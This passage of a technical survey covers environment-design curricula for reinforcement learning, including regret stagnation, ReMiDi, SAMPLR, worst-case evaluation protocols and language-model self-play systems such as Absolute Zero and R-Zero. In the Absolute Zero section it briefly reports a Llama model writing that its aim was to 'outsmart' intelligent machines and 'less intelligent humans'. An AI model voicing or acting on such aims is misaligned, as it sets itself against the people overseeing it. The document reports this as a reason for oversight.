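NCC can also use a score that extends learnability beyond pass-fail tasks. Rutherford and colleagues had suggested using the variance of the returns, but Monette and colleagues found that in several environments the variance was high on levels where the student did very badly. They therefore multiply the standard deviation of returns on a level by a bell curve centred on the average level:

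s(θ) = σ_θ × N(μ_θ; μ, σ²)

μ_θ and σ_θ are the mean and standard deviation of the student's returns on level θ. N is the density of a normal distribution with the mean μ and variance σ² of those level averages across the buffer. Suppose μ is 0.5 and σ is 0.2. A level with a mean return of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4 is two standard deviations below the average level, which multiplies its score by 0.14 relative to a level at the centre. A level with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 therefore scores more than five times as much. "Intermediate difficulty" here means close to the student's current average, so the target moves down when the student does badly everywhere.

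The tests used ten runs per method. In mazes with 60 walls, where a program could calculate regret exactly, most methods did about equally well on the usual test levels. On the solvable levels where students did worst, NCC with regret did far better than every other method. This is the result minimax regret should produce, and these mazes were also the environment in which NCC stayed closest to its theory.

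NCC's largest improvement in overall solve rate came in XLand-Minigrid, but only when it used learnability. In that environment, NCC also replaced its stored levels, and the published settings give the entropy term zero weight, which removes the strong concavity that the proof needs. So the theorem does not explain NCC's best result. An NCC run there took about three and a half hours, compared with more than nine for SFL.

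In the survival game Craftax, NCC with the generalised score beat PLR with MaxMC. SFL with the generalised score did about as well as NCC, so the score probably accounts for most of the gain in that game.

### When regret stops falling

Even if training reaches a minimax regret policy, that policy may still be bad at most levels, as Beukman and colleagues show with a mixture of T-mazes and ordinary mazes. In a T-maze, as in the fork, a right guess earns 1, but a wrong guess earns −1 instead of 0. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0.

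As at the fork, the best the student can do in a T-maze is guess with even odds, for an average return of 0. A policy that goes the right way gets 1, so the student's regret is 1.0 on both T-mazes, and training cannot lower it. Regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so the teacher always gets more regret from T-mazes. At equilibrium it chooses each T-maze half the time and never sets an ordinary maze.

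Consider two students that both guess in T-mazes:

| Student | Regret on T-mazes | Largest regret on ordinary mazes | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every ordinary maze perfectly | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Never solves an ordinary maze | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Both have minimax regret policies, so the guarantee does not distinguish them. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation. It arises when a level has irreducible regret, which no policy can remove because the student lacks the necessary information.

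Irreducible regret also weakens the protection against goal misgeneralisation. When the student can't see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the irreducible regret of the teacher's worst distribution minus that of the deployment distribution. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes that the student could learn to solve perfectly, g is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0. The student can lose at most 0.9 on those mazes, so the bound provides no protection.

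Learnability would not fix the problem either, because it also stays high on levels decided by luck, as do MaxMC and PAIRED's best-episode estimate.

### Freezing what the student has settled

The solution that Beukman and colleagues propose is to keep the minimax regret policy where it matters and improve it everywhere else. Their objective, called Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, works in stages:

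1. Find an equilibrium of the ordinary minimax regret game, and note which levels the teacher uses.
2. Freeze the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on those levels under its current policy. A situation here means the whole history of observations and actions so far.
3. Play the game again on the remaining levels. The student can change its behaviour only in situations that are not frozen.
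4. Repeat until the teacher has used every level.

In the example, the first stage freezes the student's even-odds guess in the T-mazes. The teacher can then choose only ordinary mazes, where the student can lower its regret from 0.9 to 0.

Each stage leaves the student's behaviour on earlier levels unchanged, so its regret there stays the same. Its worst-case regret on the remaining levels cannot rise, because it could always keep its old policy. The final policy is therefore still a minimax regret policy. Its behaviour in every situation it can reach is also optimal under some belief about which level it is on, as a Bayesian decision-maker's would be.

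Freezing means that if an ordinary maze begins exactly like a T-maze, the student has to start as it would in the T-maze, even if another choice would be better. A stricter rule would require minimax regret separately in each situation, but sometimes no policy can satisfy it. For example, two levels may need different first moves but look identical until after that move. The student would have to choose the right first move for each later situation before it could tell which one it would face.

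### How ReMiDi works and how it did

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) is an algorithm for this objective. The version in the experiments trained with Robust PLR on one buffer of levels for a fixed number of steps, then repeated this with new buffers. Each new buffer excluded any level where the student would observe exactly the same things throughout the episode as on a level in an earlier buffer. A single network learned from all the buffers. On later buffers, it trained only on the parts of an episode that could not have occurred on earlier levels, which approximately preserved what it had already learned.

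Beukman and colleagues used exact regret for every regret-based method, so that poor estimates could not explain the results, and trained ten students per method. When training could include both T-mazes and ordinary mazes, Robust PLR trained almost exclusively on T-mazes, and its students did poorly in ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes, and its students did much better in them. In another test, the teacher could blindfold the student, and Robust PLR soon did so nearly all the time. Its students still learned to solve many test mazes, but fewer than ReMiDi's.

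The clearest result comes from a game with 64 levers, where the one correct lever earns 1 and the rest earn −1. The teacher decides whether the student can see which lever is correct. When it is hidden, all rewards are multiplied by 10. A student that guesses then averages about −9.7, while the best possible return is 10, so its regret stays at about 19.7. When the correct lever is visible, regret is at most 2. Robust PLR hardly ever trained its students with the correct lever visible, and they failed even when they could see it. ReMiDi's students always pulled the correct lever when it was visible. When it was hidden, students trained by either method succeeded about 1 time in 64, which is the best that guessing allows.

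The last test used four simulated robots. Some levels asked the robot to walk while a disturbance altered its actions. Others asked for an arbitrary action that it had no way of knowing, with a large reward or penalty. The table gives average returns for walking without disturbances:

| Method | Ant | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Minimax adversary | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
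| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

These environments were built to contain a lot of irreducible regret. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can do well on all their levels and partly because the usual regret estimates are inaccurate. Better estimates could therefore make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level. The researchers could calculate this exactly in their tests, but it would be difficult in a complicated simulator. Each stage also depends on the previous one having reached an equilibrium, which nobody can guarantee with neural networks.

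### When the curriculum changes the odds

Hidden information causes another problem, even when the teacher still uses every kind of level. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads with occasional black ice. The car can't see the ice in advance, so how fast it should drive depends on how common ice is. A teacher that keeps choosing icy roads because they are difficult will train a car that drives too slowly in good weather.

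This is called curriculum-induced covariate shift. It does no harm when the student can infer the relevant facts from its observations, because the right action then doesn't depend on how often each level comes up. It matters for aleatoric parameters, such as the ice, which the student remains uncertain about no matter how much experience it has.

In the simplest test, the student walks through up to eight rooms with locked doors, then chooses to eat an apple or a banana. The apple is correct on 70% of levels and earns 3, and the banana is correct on the other 30% and earns 10. A wrong choice earns nothing. Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, so the banana is better. But if the teacher makes the apple correct on 80% of levels, the averages become 2.4 for the apple and 2.0 for the banana, and the student learns to prefer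 the apple.

A minimax regret student would choose the apple about 23% of the time, which makes its regret about 2.3 whichever fruit is correct. At the true frequencies, its return would average about 2.8, so using minimax regret lowers the average return by only about 0.2 here. Robust PLR did much worse because it never converged. Its teacher kept switching the correct fruit to raise the student's regret, and its students did worse than those trained on random levels, whose average return levelled off at about 1.0.

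One fix, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to take the hidden facts out of the teacher's control. The teacher still chooses the number of rooms, but a random draw at the true frequencies decides which fruit is correct. This worked well in the fruit test, where the hidden fact affects only the final reward. The disadvantage on icy roads is that a student that rarely encounters ice gets little practice driving on it.

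### Practising on ice while learning the true odds

Their full method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), lets the teacher choose as much ice as it likes but corrects what the student learns from it. At each step of a replayed level:

1. The student chooses an action from what it has observed so far.
2. SAMPLR calculates how likely each possible hidden state is, given those observations and the true frequencies, and draws one at random.
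3. It simulates the student's action in that state and trains the student on the reward and next state that result.

In the driving test, the share of icy road varied from track to track and averaged 1 in 16, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution. Suppose the student has crossed 20 sections of road and 8 of them were icy. By Bayes' rule, the expected share of ice on the rest of the track is (1 + 8)/(16 + 20), or 25%. SAMPLR simulates what comes next based on this calculation, even if the teacher picked a track that is 60% ice. The student can therefore practise in icy situations without learning to overestimate how common ice is.

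Jiang and colleagues prove that if the student is within ε of optimal on the levels with the highest regret, it is within ε of optimal on every level that can occur, including rare ones. Optimal here means the best policy that knows the true frequencies but can't see the hidden facts. Training on random levels can ensure only that the student is within ε of optimal on average, so it may do badly on rare levels.

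The table gives average returns on the Formula One tracks, with ten runs per method. The first row uses the true frequency of ice, and the other rows use a fixed share of icy road.

| Ice on the track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
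| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the true ice frequency and better on icier tracks, with statistically significant gains over the other methods from 40% ice upwards. Robust PLR came last in every row. Its students encountered less ice than the other methods' students, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. Too much caution was therefore not the problem. A regret-based teacher can evidently make a condition either too common or too rare in training, and a designer may not be able to predict which.

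SAMPLR requires some of the knowledge that minimax regret was meant to make unnecessary. The designer has to know the true frequencies of the hidden events or estimate them from samples, but does not need the frequencies of walls, routes or other things the student can see. SAMPLR also needs a simulator that it can reset to any state, and in the driving test it used a second simulator as a perfect model of the first. It also assumes that the teacher keeps using every level that can occur in deployment. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximising teacher may not, since it can put all its probability on levels with irreducible regret.

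## Judging whether a generated curriculum worked

Minimax regret concerns the levels where a student's regret is highest, but most published tests report an average over a dozen or so hand-designed levels. The student has never trained on these levels, such as Labyrinth or the Formula One tracks, so a high score at least rules out memorised routes.

### Tests on hand-designed levels

Rutherford and colleagues object that such levels are arbitrary, so success on them is weak evidence of success elsewhere. An average over them also doesn't show whether the student can handle the worst solvable levels, which environment design is meant to ensure. With 12 test mazes, a single maze can change the average by 0.08, as much as many published differences between methods.

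Some researchers also tune on levels like the ones they test on. In *minimax*, a software library for environment design, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) chose each method's settings by its solve rate on three hand-designed mazes, including Labyrinth. Earlier studies had used the same three. Settings that suit these mazes probably suit similar ones, so scores on the other test mazes may be inflated too.

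*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* points out that running test episodes in parallel can also bias the results towards short episodes. Suppose a student solves a maze half the time, taking 50 steps when it succeeds and the full 250 when it fails. If 100 copies run at once and the tester counts the first 100 episodes to finish, about 94 will be successes, because successful copies start again while the failing ones are still running. The tester should fix the number of episodes per level in advance and wait for all of them to finish.

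### The worst-case protocol

Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result over the worst few per cent of cases. It has four steps:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels that are solvable.
2. Run the trained student for ten episodes on each.
3. Pick out the α% of levels with the lowest success rates. If α is 1, that is 100 levels.
4. Run the student again on those levels, and report its average success rate in the new episodes only.

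Each student is tested on its own worst levels, and the procedure is repeated for every training run.

The second run is needed because some levels look hard only through bad luck. Gilewicz and colleagues give the example of 2,000 levels that a student solves exactly half the time, with four episodes on each. By chance, about 125 levels will have no successes and about 500 will have one. The worst quarter, 500 levels, then consists of the 125 with no successes and 375 of those with one. The student's measured success rate on them is 375 in 2,000 episodes, or 0.19. In new episodes on those 500 levels, it would score about 0.5, its true success rate.

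Ten episodes per level are too few when α is small. If the student's true success rate were 0.9 on all 10,000 levels, the 1% with the lowest measured success rates would average about 0.58.

A smaller error remains after the second run. Some levels that looked hard by chance in the first run will have displaced harder ones, so the reported figure is usually a little higher than the true worst-case average. More episodes in the first run reduce this error.

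The protocol can only find weaknesses that show up on random levels. Straight five-square corridors are so rare in random 50-wall mazes that a sample of 10,000 would contain only about two. Hand-designed levels are still useful for testing structures like these, and the two kinds of test can rank methods differently. With the quadruped Barkour, the learnability method SFL succeeded 31% of the time on fairly easy random terrain, compared with 60% for the best curriculum. On structured terrain that no method had trained on, SFL came first with 45%.

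The test levels also have to be neither too hard nor too easy. For three of the five robots, no method solved more than 5% of levels on random terrain at full difficulty, so Gilewicz and colleagues used easier terrain for their main comparison. Monette and colleagues left out single-robot JaxNav because scores on it were already close to the maximum.

Averages can hide that two methods succeed on different levels, so both Rutherford's and Gilewicz's teams also compared methods level by level. Such a comparison will show some difference by chance even between identical students. If both solve a level half the time, their measured success rates over 40 episodes each will differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

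### What to hold equal

Robust PLR plays new levels without training on them, ACCEL also plays edited ones, and PAIRED has a second student play every level. Methods that make the same number of training updates can therefore use very different amounts of simulation. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, another software library, used rounds of 32 parallel environments running for 256 steps, or 8,192 steps per round. With those settings, 30,000 updates require roughly:

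| Method | Rounds per update | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 1 | 246 million |
| Robust PLR, replaying in half of rounds | 2 | 492 million |
| PAIRED | 2 | 492 million |
| ACCEL, replay rate of 0.8 | 2.25 | 553 million |

This version of ACCEL plays four rounds of edited levels and one round of new levels for every four rounds of replay, so it plays nine rounds for every four updates.

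The two libraries were tested on the same mazes, with ten runs per method but different training budgets. Jiang and colleagues gave every method 30,000 updates. Coward and colleagues gave random levels and both forms of PLR 246 million steps, and gave PAIRED and ACCEL more in the results below. The table shows mean solve rates.

| Method | 30,000 updates | 246 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.55 | 0.69 |
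| PLR | not tested | 0.72 |
| Robust PLR | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| ACCEL | 0.83 | 0.72 (with extra steps) |
| PAIRED | 0.63 | 0.61 (with twice the steps) |

Robust PLR is far ahead of random levels in the first column and slightly behind in the second. The step limit is probably part of the reason, since 246 million steps leave robust PLR with only about 15,000 updates. But the studies also differed in other ways. Jiang and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each method, whereas Coward and colleagues used the same ones throughout. Coward and colleagues also wrote separate code for random levels, which carries unfinished episodes into the next round, while code built for PLR would have discarded them.

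The published figures for minimax have also changed. Coward and colleagues quote its solve rates as 0.70 for robust PLR and 0.73 for ACCEL, well below those in the table. Jiang and colleagues thank two researchers for finding important bugs in the library's first release, and those bugs may explain the change.

Comparing methods at equal environment steps can also skew the result, because some methods make fewer updates in the same number of steps. In JaxUED, robust PLR made fewer updates than training on random levels, so it took 1.0 hours instead of 1.5. With equal updates on older software, robust PLR took 119 hours and training on random levels took 63. The minimax library cut these times to 5 and 3 hours, and a version of robust PLR that plays new and replayed levels in parallel also took 3. Wall-clock time therefore depends on the code and hardware as well as the method.

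The right budget for comparing methods depends on which resource is scarce. If simulation is slow, environment steps matter most. On a fast simulator, updates take most of the time, so hours are a better guide. A study should report steps, updates and hours for every method so that readers can make the comparison they need, and it should keep the number of parallel environments the same. Jiang and colleagues found that raising this number from 32 to 2,048 improved test results considerably, and that larger batches needed fewer updates but more steps to reach a given solve rate.

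Tuning effort is harder to equalise because some methods have more settings. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. They first tuned PPO on random levels and kept those PPO settings for every method, which may have favoured the random baseline.

A finding of "no significant difference" is weaker evidence when it rests on few training runs, or seeds. Gilewicz and colleagues ran five seeds per method and put a method in the top group if it was not significantly worse than the best. On random terrain with the robot W01-TEK, a version of PAIRED with a mean of 70% made the top group, while random easy levels, with a mean of 90%, did not. The PAIRED runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 26 points, against 0.7 for random easy levels) that PAIRED's shortfall from the best method was not statistically significant.

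### How well random levels do

When Coward and colleagues limited mazes to 25 walls, random levels had the highest mean solve rate, at 0.54, compared with 0.47 for PLR, 0.46 for robust PLR and 0.17 for PAIRED. This surprised them, because earlier studies had mostly found random levels to be a weak baseline. They call the lead significant. The lead over PAIRED is clear, but by their figures the lead over PLR is only about 1.4 standard errors.

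Mazes are a fairly easy case for random generation. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) covers a much more varied set of tasks. Each level is a two-dimensional physics scene built from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, and the student has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. The same rules can describe a walking robot, a pinball table or a car on a ramp. Most random scenes are trivial or impossible, so the generator rejects any that are solved when the student does nothing.

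In preliminary runs, PLR and ACCEL were no better than random levels, so Matthews and colleagues selected levels with SFL. After 5 billion steps, the student could solve most of the small hand-designed levels and some of the medium ones, but it improved slowly and unevenly on the large ones. They suspect that larger random scenes are more often unsolvable.

Another test measured how quickly the trained student could learn a new level. In one level, a car must first back away from its goal to gain speed for a jump. A student trained only on that level never reached the goal in a billion steps. The student trained on varied levels solved it about 5% of the time without any practice on it, and reliably after a little practice. Only 2 of the 74 hand-designed levels showed this pattern. The result is evidence for training on varied levels, but it doesn't show that one way of choosing them is better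 than another.

PLR and ACCEL also failed to beat training on random levels in JaxNav with four robots, though SFL did. In 2025, Monette and colleagues still found adaptive methods ahead in XLand-Minigrid and Craftax. They conclude that training on random levels can be competitive in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones.

The quadruped benchmark of October 2026 included a stronger random baseline, which draws a separate difficulty for each level, anywhere from flat ground to the full range. Success rates on the unfamiliar structured terrain were:

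| Robot | Random, full difficulty | Random, mixed difficulty | Best adaptive curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 52.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Go1 | 30.2% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Go2 | 20.4% | 27.4% | 33.4% |
| Barkour | 22.3% | 34.2% | 45.2% |
| Spot | 9.9% | 11.8% | 23.2% |

Mixing difficulties closes most of the gap on the first two robots without using any information about the student. The last column is also somewhat inflated, because it reports the best of 11 methods, chosen after the results were known, and that choice depends partly on luck. On Spot, the best method was a version of PAIRED, whose antagonist's steps did not count towards the budget. ACCEL, without this allowance, reached 17.1%. Adaptive curricula still have a real advantage on Barkour and Spot, but a study that compares its teacher only with full-difficulty random levels will exaggerate the benefit of adapting.

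### Why harder-looking levels prove little

Papers on environment design often show that the teacher's levels gain walls or longer routes during training. This is weak evidence of learning, because the levels can change for other reasons. If ACCEL starts from empty rooms, random edits will tend to add walls even without selection. Rutherford and colleagues found that ACCEL's JaxNav levels tended to have the most walls, yet its students had already mastered most of those levels.

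The number of walls and the path length also may not reflect what makes a level difficult. In JaxNav, SFL's levels had slightly fewer walls and only slightly longer routes than PLR's, but its students did much better. The useful levels required a lot of turning and steering around obstacles. In XLand-Minigrid, SFL chose tasks with fewer rules than average but still produced better students. Jiang and colleagues' parallel version of robust PLR ended up with longer routes than the ordinary version, but its solve rate was 0.80, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary version.

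A drop in complexity is more informative, since it often accompanies a teacher's entropy collapse or a protagonist that has fallen behind. But what the drop means depends on how complexity is defined. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* records the path length of an unsolvable maze as 0, so a falling average could mean either that the mazes are getting easier or that more of them are unsolvable.

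### What to log

| Quantity | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Success rate on training levels | Near 100%: the student is practising what it has mastered. Near 0%: the levels are too hard or impossible. |
| Average learnability, p(1 − p), of selected levels | No higher than for random levels: the score is not finding useful ones. In JaxNav, SFL's selected levels averaged 0.22 and random levels 0.01. |
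| Share of solvable levels | Falling: the teacher or its edits are producing impossible levels. |
| Teacher's entropy and variety of levels | Falling sharply: the teacher has settled on a few designs. |
| Wall count, path length or track complexity | Falling: possible collapse, especially if training returns stay high. |
| Gap between protagonist and antagonist | Large and lasting while levels get simpler: the protagonist has fallen behind. |
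| Success on a fixed set of random levels, including the worst | Flat while training returns rise: the student's progress is not carrying over. |
| Results of each training run | A few runs near zero: the average hides outright failures. |
| Steps, updates and hours | Unequal between methods: a bigger budget may explain the better result. |

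## Language models that write their own training problems

The student in a teacher-student curriculum can also be a language model, and each level can be a maths problem or a short program to analyse. A language model can write such problems as well as solve them, so one network can be both teacher and student, or two copies can take one role each. Researchers in this area usually call the teacher the proposer and the student the solver.

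### Learning from checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its reasoning and a final answer, and a program compares that answer with the recorded correct answer. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and it comes only at the end, as in a maze.

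PPO relies on a critic to predict the return. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the group's average reward serves as the prediction. Attempt i, with reward R_i, gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then maximises

average over tokens of min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ) A_i) − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

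Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. As in PPO, clipping removes the incentive to move ρ far from 1. The last term penalises drift from a reference model.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward μ is 0.25 and the standard deviation σ is 0.43. Each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the tokens of the right attempts become more probable. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then adds only the drift penalty to the gradient, much as a navigating agent learns nothing from a maze whose goal is walled off. This happens to 92% of groups of eight when the true success rate is 1%, but to fewer than 1% of groups when it is 50%.

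### Selecting existing problems by learnability

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applies learnability, p(1 − p), directly to language models. It draws four times as many questions as it needs from a human-written dataset, has the model attempt each one eight times, and trains the model on those with the highest estimated learnability. The method is nearly the same as Sampling For Learnability, with maths questions in place of random mazes.

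They also proved that the expected improvement from a single small training step is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, which is at most the learnability, p(1 − p), times a factor that depends on the network. The proof assumes that certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated. This upper bound rules out a large improvement when learnability is low, but it doesn't guarantee one when learnability is high. Foster and colleagues found that training on highly learnable questions did not always help, partly because progress on training questions carried over poorly to test questions.

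The bound does not apply in this form to GRPO, because GRPO divides by σ. This makes the squared advantages add up to 8 in any group of eight attempts that includes both successes and failures, so a problem solved once in eight attempts gets as much total weight as one solved four times.

In five comparisons on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, selection raised final test accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. It matched the ordinary method's best accuracy in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, but the extra attempts made some of those steps slower. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so a 2.5-fold reduction in steps on one dataset cut the time by about half.

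Selecting questions, like curating mazes, is limited to those that already exist. As the model improved, learnable questions became harder to find. On one dataset, the researchers had to double the pool of candidate questions as the model's training accuracy approached 95%.

### Absolute Zero: Python fixes the answer

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write and solve its own programming tasks. Every task comes from three parts: a program, an input and the output that the program gives for that input. The solver has to work out the part that is missing:

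- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and finds an input that produces it.
- In induction, it gets some pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that also works on hidden pairs.

For the first two kinds, the proposer writes a program and an input. Python then runs the program on that input to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to work it out. Abduction tasks are always solvable because the proposer picks an input first, much as the teacher in asymmetric self-play has to reach a goal before setting it. For induction, the proposer takes a stored program and writes new inputs and the description.

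A task is valid if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages, and gives the same output twice. The solver then attempts the task several times. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if s is above 0 and below 1, and 0 otherwise

An invalid proposal costs the proposer 1 point. A wrong answer in the right format costs the solver half a point.

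The reward r is closer to regret than to learnability, although Zhao and colleagues call it a learnability reward. When each attempt scores 0 or 1, r equals the best attempt's score minus the average score. The population version of PAIRED used the same formula, but with several students instead of one solver's repeated attempts. With eight attempts, r is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.125 for a task solved seven times, although both tasks have the same learnability. The expected reward for eight attempts is highest when the true success rate is about 26%. *More*, a system from October 2026, still uses this reward with eight attempts.

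Absolute Zero doesn't filter tasks by difficulty. It stores every valid task, whatever reward the task received, and the solver may practise on it later. It also uses a variant of policy gradient instead of GRPO. This variant compares each reward with the average for the same role and kind of task, so a task that the solver always fails still produces a nonzero advantage. But every answer to that task gets the same advantage, so the task adds noise without favouring any answer.

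The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on nine coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in maths, which the training tasks did not target. Larger models gained more. A 3-billion-parameter model improved by 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model by 13.2. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, and it once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took that statement as a sign that such training still needs oversight.

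### R-Zero: the solver votes on the answer

Most questions do not come with a program that computes the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver's own majority decide. They start with two copies of one model, a proposer (which they call the Challenger) and a solver, and repeat three stages:

1. The proposer trains while the solver stays fixed. The proposer writes maths questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the recorded one.
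2. The trained proposer writes 8,000 questions. A question enters the training data only if between three and seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the majority. A filter of this kind, which decides which self-generated problems a model may train on, is a gate.
3. The solver trains with GRPO on the questions that passed, earning 1 for matching the recorded answer and 0 otherwise.

If v is the share of answers that agree with the majority, the proposer's reward is

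r = max(0, 1 − 2|v − ½| − (size of the question's cluster ÷ batch size))

The first part of the reward is highest when half the answers agree. The second part penalizes repetition, using clusters of similarly worded questions. In a batch of 128, a question on which 70% of the answers agree (v = 0.7) gets a reward of 0.6 before the penalty, and 0.35 after it if the question belongs to a cluster of 32.

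The formula resembles learnability, but v measures agreement instead of correctness, so a question gets the maximum reward when half its answers contain the same mistake. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which reuses this reward, accordingly defines v as a vote share.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on human-labelled maths problems gave about 50.6, so the self-written questions were almost as useful. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3 to 31.2. Removing the gate lowered the maths average by 1.7 points and the general reasoning average by 4.5, and removing the repetition penalty lowered them by 3.3 and 2.4.

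Later systems vary how they filter problems and reward the proposer. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), tool-use tasks pass the filter if the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of ten attempts, while a checker must confirm that each puzzle has a single solution. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the proposer also earns a reward when several versions of the solver disagree.

### Solver-Grounded Self-Play: an external program finds the optimum

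Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, used a stronger checker. Their system, OPT-Zero, learns to turn written descriptions of planning problems into mathematics and code. In one early problem, a company makes two products. Product A earns $5 a unit and takes 2 units of material and 4 hours of labour, while product B earns $4 and takes 3 units and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours of labour. If the company can make fractions of a unit, the best plan is 7.5 of A and 35 of B, for a profit of $177.50.

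The proposer writes a story, a formal model (the variables, the quantity to optimise and the constraints) and code to solve the model. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solves the formal model to produce the recorded answer. The solver sees only the story and has to reconstruct the rest. One network plays both roles, training first as proposer and then as solver in each round.

The proposer's reward multiplies three numbers:

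R = R_valid × R_correct × R_struct

R_valid is 1 if Gurobi finds an optimum and 0 if the model is unreadable, contradictory or unbounded. R_correct is 1 if the proposer's own code gets the same optimum and 0.3 if it doesn't. R_struct, between 0.2 and 1, rewards problems with enough variables and constraints that depend on one another. Its targets follow the typical size of problems that have recently been moderately hard for the solver. Gur and colleagues' bonus for the number of web components also used size as a proxy for difficulty.

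The success rate therefore affects the proposer's reward only through these targets. Measuring it for every draft would have required many more attempts by the solver. The version trained with the structural reward did better on all six benchmarks than a version trained on success rates, but the two also used different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

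Success rates matter more at the gate. The solver attempts each valid problem eight times:

| Successes in 8 attempts | What happens to the problem |
|---|---|
| 0 | Removed |
| 1–2 | Hard: gets half the weight in the solver's training sample |
| 3–6 | Medium: gets 30% |
| 7 | Easy: gets 20% |
| 8 | Removed |

Over 15 rounds, the solver never solved 55.7% of the proposer's valid problems, so these were unusable for training at the time. It solved another 32.3% between one and six times and the remaining 12.0% seven or eight times.

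A problem that the solver always fails may have a story that does not match its formal model, so removing problems with no successes filters out some of these mismatches. GRPO alone does not explain the removal, because the solver gets partial credit, for example for code that runs but returns the wrong number, and eight failures can therefore still earn different rewards.

Training took about 73 hours on four H100 processors. The average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on six benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 81.6%, close to the 83.9% of the best model trained on outside data. Jiang, Wu and colleagues tested a 31-billion-parameter model on large industrial problems, where its accuracy rose only from 8.9% to 11.7%.

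### How much comes from training the proposer

A language model that has had no training as a proposer can still write problems when asked. This makes a natural baseline, much like random levels in a maze. All three teams ran it:

| System and starting model | Before training | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7B | 39.8 | 45.4 | 46.8 |
| R-Zero, 4B (maths) | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
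| R-Zero, 8B (maths) | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OPT-Zero, 8B | 56.2 | 75.1 | 81.6 |

The untrained proposer accounts for about 80% of the gain in the first row, a third in the second, two thirds in the third and three quarters in the last. Training the proposer seems to help in every case, but most of the gain came from practising on self-written problems even without that training, except in R-Zero's smaller model. The tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so the 1.4-point difference for Absolute Zero could be noise.

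An "untrained" proposer is a stronger baseline than random mazes for two reasons. The model has already learned from pretraining what a sensible problem looks like. In Absolute Zero and OPT-Zero, the proposer also shares its weights with the solver, so training the solver changes the proposer too. Jiang, Wu and colleagues found that training only the solver made the proposer's code correct more often.

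### What carries over from mazes

The three properties that the setter-solver method separated all have counterparts here:

| Property | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | OPT-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: the problem is well posed and its recorded answer is correct | The program runs and gives the same output twice | A format check, then a majority vote | Gurobi finds an optimum |
| Feasibility: how often the solver succeeds | Share of answers that Python accepts | Share of answers that agree with the majority | Share of eight attempts that match the optimum |
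| Coverage: variety | The prompt shows earlier tasks and asks for a different one | Penalty for similar questions | The prompt shows an earlier problem; the store limits problems with the same structure |

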